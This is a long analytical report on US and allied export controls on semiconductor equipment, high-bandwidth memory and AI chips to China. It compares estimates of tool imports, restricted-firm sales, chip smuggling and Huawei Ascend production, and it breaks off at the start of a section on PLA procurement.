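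Customs data show that China imported almost $26 billion of chipmaking machinery in the first seven months of 2024, a record, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese imports of chip gear hit record US$26 billion this year*. At that rate, the full-year total would be about $44 billion. That is similar to the five companies' $38 billion, and sales by smaller foreign suppliers could plausibly explain the difference.

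Chinese customs figures for direct imports from the United States greatly understate how much chipmaking equipment American companies still sell to China despite the controls. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, which republishes a Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data, puts these imports at about $2 billion in 2025, the lowest since 2017. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. Much of the difference is due to their factories in Southeast Asia. Imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion in 2025, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

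Even if every machine shipped from Singapore and Malaysia were American, the total would be about $11 billion, $8 billion less than American firms' revenue from China. That revenue includes servicing and software, which customs doesn't count as machinery, and American firms also have factories in other countries. Japan and the Netherlands were the largest sources by shipment origin between 2020 and 2025, with over $42 billion and $35 billion respectively.

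Customs codes are also a poor guide to what a machine can do. The international codes for chipmaking equipment include some machines for making solar cells and parts of machines for making flat screens, while some chipmaking tools fall under other codes. None of the codes distinguishes a tool for 7 nm chips from one for car chips, or identifies the fab that received it. In company accounts, "China" usually means the location of the fab, so the figures include sales to foreign-owned fabs there. That can't distort the figures much, because state-owned enterprises provided 69 per cent of the five companies' Chinese revenue in 2024.

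### The rush for DUV machines

Lithography machines matter most here because Chinese firms can't yet replace them. By number of machines, China's share of ASML's sales rose quickly, as the House Select Committee on the CCP found:

| Type of ASML machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV (no water) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

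The Dutch government stopped sales of ASML's newer immersion models to China from late 2023. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. SMIC can also make 7 nm chips with the older machine, though with lower yields, so the restriction affected China's machine purchases much more than its chipmaking capability.

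In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) puts the 2024 purchases at 90 immersion machines, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire worked on export controls in the White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

Figures for the whole Chinese fleet are less reliable. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers bought over $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and that more than 300 are thought to be running, but it gives no source for either number. The $13 billion looks low for all DUV machines, because ASML alone received more than $11.5 billion from China in 2024, including for servicing. It may cover only immersion machines. *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in lithography, estimates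 that China has 350 immersion machines worth over $25 billion, or roughly $70 million each. At that price, $13 billion would buy about 185 machines, so China may have bought around half its fleet in little more than two years.

The rush to buy machines seems to be over. China accounted for about 14 per cent of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026, down from 33 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. (Nikkei's figure for 2025 is 29 per cent, possibly because it includes servicing and the 33 per cent figure does not.) One weak quarter isn't good evidence that the controls have started to work, because fabs would also stop ordering if they had already bought years' worth of machines.

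### How much went to restricted firms

The House Select Committee on the CCP counts a Chinese company as restricted if it, or a known parent or affiliate, is on the Entity List, a Treasury list that bars American investment, or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A sale to such a company is not necessarily illegal, and the committee alleges no violations by any toolmaker. The table compares its figures for 2024 with McGuire's totals for the same year:

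| Seller | Sales to firms restricted at the time | All sales to China | Restricted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | $0.8 billion | over $20 billion | about 4% |
| ASML | $3.0 billion | over $11.5 billion | about 26% |
| TEL | $1.2 billion | over $5.5 billion | about 22% |

American companies' sales to restricted firms fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while ASML's and TEL's more than tripled. The American rules clearly constrained American companies. ASML's extra sales can hardly have come from American firms' business, since no American firm makes comparable lithography machines, but TEL competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials.

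Firms that were already restricted when they bought the tools accounted for about $5 billion of the $38 billion, or 13 per cent. The share is far higher if firms that Washington listed later are included. From 2022 to 2024, four of the five toolmakers got 45 per cent of their Chinese revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025.

In the most striking case, the share of Lam's Chinese revenue from firms already under restriction fell from 29 per cent in 2023 to 7 per cent in 2024, while the share from firms that would soon be restricted rose from about 10 to 52 per cent. The committee suspects that the new customers were taking over the work of the old ones. The sales data can't prove this, because a wave of new fabs would produce the same pattern, but shared ownership makes the suspicion more credible. A company owned by the city of Shenzhen controls two of the new customers,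 SwaySure and Pengxinxu, as well as Pengxinwei, a fab in Huawei's network that Washington had listed in 2022.

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), written for SemiAnalysis, estimated that fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world. More than half of the equipment came from American companies, which could sell to most of these fabs without a licence until the United States listed several of them in December 2024. The estimate depends on which fabs one attributes to Huawei, which has good reason to hide the connections.

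The US government approved some sales to restricted firms. Between January 2021 and late 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. Officials approved 149, denied 27, and returned or had yet to decide the rest. The policy at the time allowed most equipment that was not uniquely needed for chips at 10 nm and below, and the approved tools were probably for mature chips. But the licence data don't identify the items, so nobody outside the government and the companies can check this.

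Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, was already developing a 7 nm process when the United States halted some tool shipments to it. Its Huali business had been working on the process since 2025, with support from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, and McGuire's testimony that November named Huali among unlisted companies of concern because of this work. The Commerce Department ordered toolmakers to halt some shipments to two Hua Hong plants only in April 2026, according to Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The order doesn't take back machines that had already arrived, and Hua Hong may be able to replace the blocked ones with foreign or Chinese equivalents.

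### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

A Chinese company that builds its own etching machine still needs vacuum pumps, plasma power supplies, valves and precision stages. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from outside vendors. Large Chinese toolmakers, most of them on the Entity List, can still buy many of these parts from Japanese and European vendors.

McGuire calls this a "significant loophole". Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subcomponents, and toolmakers often design a machine to accept the same kind of part from several vendors. A Chinese toolmaker that loses its American supplier can therefore switch to a Japanese one with fairly little redesign. Ball (2025), who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, warned in *Export Control Loopholes*, testimony at the same hearing, that American and allied firms may still sell China even some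 subcomponents of EUV machines.

Nobody has published a total for this trade. Customs codes group parts for chipmaking machines together, so a replacement pump for an ASML machine in Shanghai and a pump for a new Chinese etcher fall under the same code. McGuire bases the case on what the rules allow and how toolmakers buy parts, rather than on a count of shipments.

McGuire considers chipmaking tools and their subcomponents the most important target for export controls. The United States can limit China's supply of AI chips only as long as China can't make equivalents, and China can't make advanced chips without foreign tools. There are also few suppliers, and their products are exceptionally hard to copy. McGuire thinks a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a process from 2004.

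Within that group, McGuire puts finished tools before parts, and the first recommendation is a nationwide ban on tools that can process 300 mm wafers. For parts, McGuire proposes using the foreign direct product rule to stop allied companies from supplying Chinese toolmakers unless their governments adopt matching controls. In February 2026 the leaders of two House committees asked for similar nationwide controls on all tools and subcomponents "that China cannot produce indigenously", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). A list defined that way would need constant revision as Chinese firms improve.

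The industry association SEMI replies that governments should tailor controls narrowly to specific security concerns and apply them jointly. It objects to the United States acting alone where customers can buy from foreign competitors. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, similarly told Nikkei Asia that Europe and Japan can supply many of the parts Chinese toolmakers can't get from the United States. McGuire would agree with much of this, since the point of binding allied firms is to stop them from filling the gap. McGuire and SEMI disagree about how broad the controls should be and whether to compel allied firms to follow them. A ban on every 300 mm tool isn't narrow, because car chips and other mature products use the same wafers, and extending American law to Japanese pumps would impose controls on Japanese firms without Japan's agreement.

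Toolmakers also warn about lost income. Applied Materials projected losing $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue in its 2026 financial year, and Lam expected China's share of its revenue to fall from 43 per cent to below 30, according to The Next Web. Patel and colleagues argued in 2024 that toolmakers could survive such losses, because American toolmakers had two of their best years ever after the first controls. But much of that income came from Chinese buyers rushing to order before the rules tightened, which weakens the evidence. A better argument is that chips have to be made somewhere. Executives at ASML, KLA and Applied Materials all told investors, before or soon after the controls tightened, that if China could not expand, customers elsewhere would build the fabs instead. The boom in AI chips since then makes that more likely.

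Chinese toolmakers have kept growing although they cannot freely buy most American parts. CSET's *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) puts their share of the world market in 2025 at 12.6 per cent for machines that polish wafers flat, 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning, and 9.8 per cent for deposition, where their share rose 2.4 points in a year. In lithography it was 0.2 per cent. The growth in the easier categories is consistent with allied parts replacing American ones, but Chinese parts could also explain it. An executive at a Taiwanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that a Chinese version now exists of every foreign tool and component, though perhaps a less durable or reliable one. If so, a ban on allied parts would make Chinese machines worse for a while but would not stop their production.

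### TSMC's dies and Korean memory

Huawei has not been able to order advanced chips from TSMC openly since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die, and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of leading-edge wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms, which they considered few compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had processed for Huawei.

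A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C, so a thousand wafers would hold about 80,000 dies. Each accelerator uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 40,000 accelerators before losses to defects.

Later estimates are much higher. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials had told it Huawei had more than 2 million TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis later put the number at about 2.9 million. Even 2 million dies would need at least 25,000 wafers, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of "thousands". Either the leak was several times larger than analysts first realised, or the later figures are too high. TSMC knows how many wafers it made for each customer but has not published the figures. Dismantling an accelerator can confirm where its die came from, but not how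 many others exist.

By contrast, Huawei could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally until the American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and traders had expected the controls for months. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators, while the 2.9 million dies would be enough for about 1.45 million. The close match might mean that Huawei bought memory to suit its supply of dies, but both numbers come from the same analysts, who may have used one to estimate the other.

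Stocks like these delay the effect of a control without preventing it. An analysis cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP expected Huawei to make 800,000 910C chips in 2025 and about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. By this estimate, the leak gave Huawei much higher output for roughly one year. The committee attributes the 2025 figure to HBM wafers from a foundry, apparently confusing TSMC's dies with the Korean memory.

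### Finished chips

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of these chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that reached mainland China or Hong Kong through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. At the average purchase price of about $30,000 per chip, the purchases and shipments together would total roughly 500 chips.

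C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an undercount because it included only chips that the documents explicitly mention. Its report also examines Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. That total doesn't measure diversion, because a company's ownership doesn't show where its chips ended up, and a data centre in Southeast Asia could legally serve Chinese customers during those years.

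American prosecutors have found much larger flows than C4ADS traced. In one case announced in December 2025, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Criminal cases are a poor basis for estimating the total, though, because they cover only people who were caught and often include chips that officials seized before they reached China.

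Estimates of the whole trade are therefore very rough. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That central estimate is almost 300 times the number C4ADS traced over a longer period. Because the range is so wide, claims that smuggling is rising or falling should carry little weight unless they come from a consistent data series.

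### How long each leak lasts

A smuggled accelerator can be useful for several years, while a lithography machine can help produce new accelerators for decades if it is maintained. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an immersion machine makes a million exposures a year, a wafer of accelerators needs 50 of them, and each wafer yields 10 finished accelerators, one machine could do the immersion work for 200,000 accelerators a year. These would be weaker than Nvidia's, but there would be more of them than the 140,000 chips in the central estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

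Multiplying that figure by 300 machines would be wrong, because many of them print mature chips, phone processors and ordinary memory, and making an accelerator also requires HBM and dozens of other tools. The comparison still suggests that a licence for one lithography machine deserves more scrutiny than a large shipment of chips. Parts that a Chinese company uses to build tools have a similarly long effect, perhaps a longer one, because the company also learns from each machine it builds.

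Because installed tools are durable, a ban on new ones is unlikely to bring quick results. The House Select Committee on the CCP claims that without foreign tool sales, China's advanced chip production "would grind to a halt". That claim is too strong for a ban on new machines alone, but more plausible if the ban also covers parts and servicing, as in some versions of the MATCH Act. McGuire doubts that China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help, and Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that the broadest possible controls could leave existing fabs badly handicapped or inoperable within six months.

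@lithos_graphein thinks that ending ASML's servicing would be a serious mistake. While ASML maintains the machines, it controls their detailed performance data, which even the fabs can't see. If it left, Chinese toolmakers could take the machines apart and use the data to learn how ASML improves them. The engineer expects that access to help China far more than the lost wafer production would hurt it. This assumes Chinese firms can extract and understand the data, which the engineer asserts but can't demonstrate in advance. If ASML left, output might well fall in the first year or two, and Chinese lithography might then improve.

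Chinese fabs already appear to be preparing for a parts shortage. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that the fabs are buying foreign equipment aggressively while they can, and reusing consumable parts from one machine to repair others.

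## Production estimates: how many AI chips China can make

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend accelerators it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to more than 800,000, and forecasts for 2026 run from about 250,000 to 1.5 million. Much of this spread comes from counting different things, such as what Chinese factories could make on their own and what Huawei could assemble from stockpiled foreign parts.

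### The scarcest input sets the total

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, so the scarcest of the three limits how many a country can finish:

finished chips = the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity)

Suppose a foundry devotes 10,000 wafers a month to a chip like Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If each wafer has room for 60 dies and 30 per cent of them work, the foundry makes 10,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.30 = 2.16 million good dies a year, enough for 1.08 million chips. But if the country has only 2 million HBM stacks, it can finish only 250,000 chips, and more than three-quarters of the good dies go into storage.

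Raising the logic yield would not increase this country's chip output. Output would fall only if the yield dropped below about 7 per cent, when the foundry would make fewer than the 500,000 dies that the memory can serve. Real yields are very uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites estimates of 5 to 20 per cent for Ascend dies, compared with a likely 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's Blackwell. In this example, logic would limit output only near the bottom of the Ascend range.

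SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 a month only in December, and that it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. These two assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

### Huawei's output in 2025

The lowest figure for 2025 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000".

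Later figures are about four times as high. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts Huawei's Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 for 2025, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

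Kessler and IDC could both be right if Kessler meant chips that China could make without foreign parts. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so the Ascend accelerators that SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 and 2025 needed roughly 2 million dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million from TSMC. Even if a fifth of those were lost in packaging, Huawei could have built all of the accelerators with TSMC dies, so shipment figures don't show that SMIC made any of the dies.

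Patel and colleagues think SMIC made many Ascend dies. They reject the 200,000 figure because SMIC would soon need only a small percentage of its advanced capacity to make over a million dies a year. Capacity is weaker evidence of production than SMIC dies found in finished accelerators would be. In late 2025 the Institute for Progress noted that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC logic and Korean memory.

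*China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), by the Huawei sceptic McGuire, used 400,000 chips as the median case for 2025 and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. If IDC is right, the aggressive case was the accurate one. McGuire also attributed to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the firm's own text gives 805,000 for 2025 and, for 2026, a figure close to the one McGuire cited.

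### Forecasts and targets for 2026

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to collapse this year. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that foreign HBM would run out by the end of the year and that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Its estimate divides as follows. The last column applies its conversion to Nvidia H100s, at roughly 0.5 for a 950 and 0.8 for a 910C:

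| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |

Half of these chips use slower memory, so they are unaffected by the HBM shortage. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. They also expected the stockpile to run out sooner. The forecasts for chips made with Chinese HBM alone are close, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000, though partly by coincidence. Epoch AI's figure is for the 950DT, which has four stacks compared with the 910C's eight, so it requires only about 1 million usable stacks, half of what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make.

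The smuggling estimate is the least certain part of the table. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products and an assumed price per gigabyte, and calls the result speculative.

Huawei's targets for 2026 are about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 two-die accelerators, so that figure should not be confused with the 1.5 million chips in the Wall Street Journal report. Tom's Hardware reports a later target of about 750,000 950PRs, and says Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion.

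Huawei's revenue target can be used to check estimates of its chip output. At the start of the year, a 950PR card sold for about 60,000 yuan and a 910C board for about 90,000, according to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. At those prices, Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12 billion without any 950DT sales. The target therefore supports an output of about 1.2 million chips, but the 950DTs, which are due only this quarter, are less certain. The check is only rough because Huawei uses some of its chips itself.

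Estimates for the whole country are harder to compare. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* predicts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million from Chinese vendors that year, so DIGITIMES must be leaving out many of the weaker chips.

| Estimate | Year | Figure | What it counts |
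|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | at most 200,000 | Huawei's production capacity |
| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 | Huawei's 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends, including those with foreign parts |
| IDC | 2025 | 812,000 | Huawei's shipments |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese HBM allows |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascends with any memory |
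| DIGITIMES | 2026 | 2.12 million | High-end chips from all Chinese vendors |
| IAPS | 2026 | 1–2% of US companies' output | AI chips made in China |

### From chips to computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia this year, but that they will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million. Most of the apparent conflict between reports of a Huawei boom and reports of a huge Chinese deficit comes from whether output is measured in chips or in computing power.

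IAPS does not show how it reached 1–2 per cent, but the Institute for Progress had already published the same range for Huawei. Feith (2026) repeats the range in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee and credits the Institute, so the three should probably count as one estimate. The Institute took two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output, from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, and converted them into 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. American companies' output would be 6.89 million B300-equivalents, most of it made in Taiwan. Huawei's output would therefore equal between 0.9 and 2.3 per cent of the American total. If other Chinese designers together produce half as much as Huawei, the average of the two forecasts rises to 167,000, or 2.4 per cent.

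Epoch AI's newer estimate for Huawei alone would be about 3.4 per cent of the Institute's American total. It is higher mainly because Huawei is making more chips than either forecast expected. But IAPS refers to chips China produces domestically, and counting only the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM lowers the share to about 1.9 per cent. A range of 1–2 per cent is therefore still reasonable for Huawei chips with Chinese memory, but too low for everything Huawei can ship.

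Changing the number of chips has little effect on this comparison. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, but their total computing power is still only 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, uses higher figures for Huawei than US officials do. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The Wire China points out that even on Nvidia's figures, Huawei's output would be far below Nvidia's.

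Peak arithmetic speed overstates Huawei's performance where software is the problem. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as an H100. For work that depends on memory, the same measure understates Huawei's performance. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2026 is 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's by memory bandwidth, compared with about 0.5 per cent by arithmetic speed.

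### HBM is the present limit

The best evidence that memory limits Huawei's output is that the company has more logic dies than it has memory for. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM for every advanced logic die, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They also report that in the 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or access to TSMC.

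Prices also suggest that HBM is scarce. Huawei raised the price of its 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months this summer, and Cambricon raised that of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. The Standard reports that Chinese firms pay several times the foreign price for HBM on the grey market. But the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, has also risen by about a third since January, so strong demand and the worldwide rise in ordinary memory prices must explain part of the increase in chip prices.

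By some estimates, China is further behind its rivals in advanced logic than in memory. The Institute for Progress estimates that America and its partners had 170 to 180 times China's effective capacity for advanced logic in 2025, after adjusting for quality and yield, but will make only 70 times as much HBM in 2026. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China three to five years behind in logic and three to four in memory. But which of the two limits Huawei's accelerator production depends on how many dies SMIC makes relative to the HBM available to go with them.

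Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ, so the size of the die surplus is somewhat uncertain. Patel and colleagues put its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to raise it fivefold to 100,000, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. SMIC also has to make phone chips on the same lines. If capacity is at the lower figure and yields are very poor, logic dies could limit production almost as much as memory does. Packaging is unlikely to be the main limit, though Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of packages fail.

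The December 2024 ban on HBM sales has probably done more than any other upstream control to reduce the number of accelerators Huawei can make this year. Lifting only that ban would let Huawei pair Korean memory with dies it already has or can get from SMIC, while lifting only the ban on EUV machines would hardly change this year's output. The HBM ban is this effective partly because the foundry rules keep Huawei from ordering better logic dies from TSMC.

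CXMT's slow progress is probably due more to the difficulty of stacking memory well than to export controls. According to Patel and colleagues, in September 2025 CXMT was not on the Entity List, had stockpiled years' worth of tools, and could still buy equipment for the vertical wiring in HBM from Japanese suppliers.

IAPS gives the most credit to the EUV ban. That is more persuasive for the performance of each chip than for the number of chips, and performance will matter more as Chinese memory output grows. Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two parts:

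| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028, a large new supply of HBM would help Huawei less than it would today, because Huawei would be pairing each gigabyte with a much weaker processor than Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year, Huawei's output would be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

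### Who supplies the Chinese market

Chinese vendors sold 1.65 million, or 41 per cent, of the roughly 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to IDC data in Khaleej Times. Nvidia sold 2.2 million cards, or 55 per cent, and AMD about 160,000. Huawei sold half of the Chinese vendors' cards, Alibaba's T-Head sold 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin sold about 116,000 each.

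Forecasts for 2026 differ widely. TrendForce projected a domestic share of 50 per cent, while *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports a forecast of 90 per cent. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate AI servers. Huang has said that Nvidia's share has fallen to zero.

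Chinese vendors' market share can rise without an increase in domestic output. If they sold the same 1.65 million cards in 2026 as in 2025 and foreign sales fell to 180,000, their share would rise from 41 to 90 per cent. To replace all the foreign cards sold in 2025, they would have to ship 4 million cards a year in total, nearly twice DIGITIMES's narrower forecast for 2026. Even that might not replace the lost computing power, because Nvidia's cards are generally more powerful.

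Imports appear to have fallen sharply. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, reports that Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments" of H200s compared with the number the government had licensed. Large sales would have greatly increased China's supply. An H200 has the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so the 3 million H200s in one of McGuire's scenarios would provide more than three times the computing power of all the Ascends that Huawei is making this year.

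### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that the controls have helped Beijing achieve what decades of industrial policy could not. The government had long urged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and tools, but the foreign ones were better, so domestic suppliers struggled to find buyers. The controls gave companies their own reason to switch by raising the danger that foreign supplies would suddenly stop.

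The best evidence in the CSIS paper concerns chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, despite state support since 2014. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, and reached about 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition. Some of this growth may reflect differences in measurement, since Bernstein's figure for 2026 is only 28 per cent. The paper also cites a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022, but the main controls began that October and can't explain much of a full-year decline.

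Patel and colleagues argue, and CSIS accepts, that China wanted chip self-sufficiency long before the export controls. Beijing launched its largest programme in 2014 and 2015 and has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. It aimed to meet 70 per cent of domestic chip demand by 2025 but reached about 30 per cent. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has since set a goal of more than 70 per cent across the whole chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

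Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) argues that China sped up its existing efforts to produce chips domestically after American restrictions began in 2019, and that renewed US chip sales would not slow those efforts. If that is right, the controls have already had much of their effect on Chinese policy, and relaxing them now would not reverse it.

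The critics of the controls have a good case on tools for mature chips, which CSIS says probably account for most of the recent gains, but a much weaker one on AI chips, where output remains very low. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's wafer capacity for HBM grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The controls could have both sped up Chinese toolmaking and reduced Chinese AI chip production.

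### A comparison that could settle it

Comparing Chinese fabs' tool purchases before and after October 2022 can't separate the effect of US export controls from that of subsidies and the boom in chip investment. Comparing fabs with each other would be better, because the US restricted them at different times. It added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020, but several fabs linked to Huawei only in December 2024. If the controls lead fabs to replace foreign tools with Chinese ones, a fab's purchases of Chinese tools should jump after it is listed, relative to unlisted fabs that make similar chips. If Chinese state policy is the cause, both groups should switch at about the same rate. The comparison would probably understate the effect of the controls, because an unlisted fab that expects to be next has reason to switch early.

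CSET's market share data allow only a cruder test of whether state policy or export controls drove Chinese toolmakers' growth. The toolmakers gained the most share in simple testing and stripping machines and almost none in lithography, which is among the most tightly controlled products. This pattern fits a state-led drive that started with the easiest products, but export controls could also have produced it by encouraging all Chinese toolmakers.

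For AI chips, the right comparison is with what China would have made if it had kept access to foreign memory and Nvidia had kept access to Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis's figure of 5 million Ascend 910Cs accounts only for the first condition. Chinese companies might not have wanted that many if they could have bought better chips from Nvidia, which is the strongest point in CSIS's favour.

Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) predicted that H200 sales would do little to slow China's drive to make its own chips, because Beijing would reserve part of the market for domestic chips and Huawei could not meet the remaining demand anyway. If Nvidia had sold many H200s in China under the licences, analysts could have tested this by watching whether orders for Huawei's Ascend chips fell, but too few H200s have arrived to do so.

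## Procurement records: what AI chips the Chinese military tries to buy

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise many of their purchases on public websites so that companies can bid. In hundreds of these notices, the PLA requests Nvidia chips, often by model number, and many of the notices date from after the United States restricted the chips. Researchers mostly agree about what PLA units have requested, but disagree about how much of it arrived and whether the United States should respond by limiting how many chips reach China as a whole.

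### Why the PLA buys from civilian suppliers

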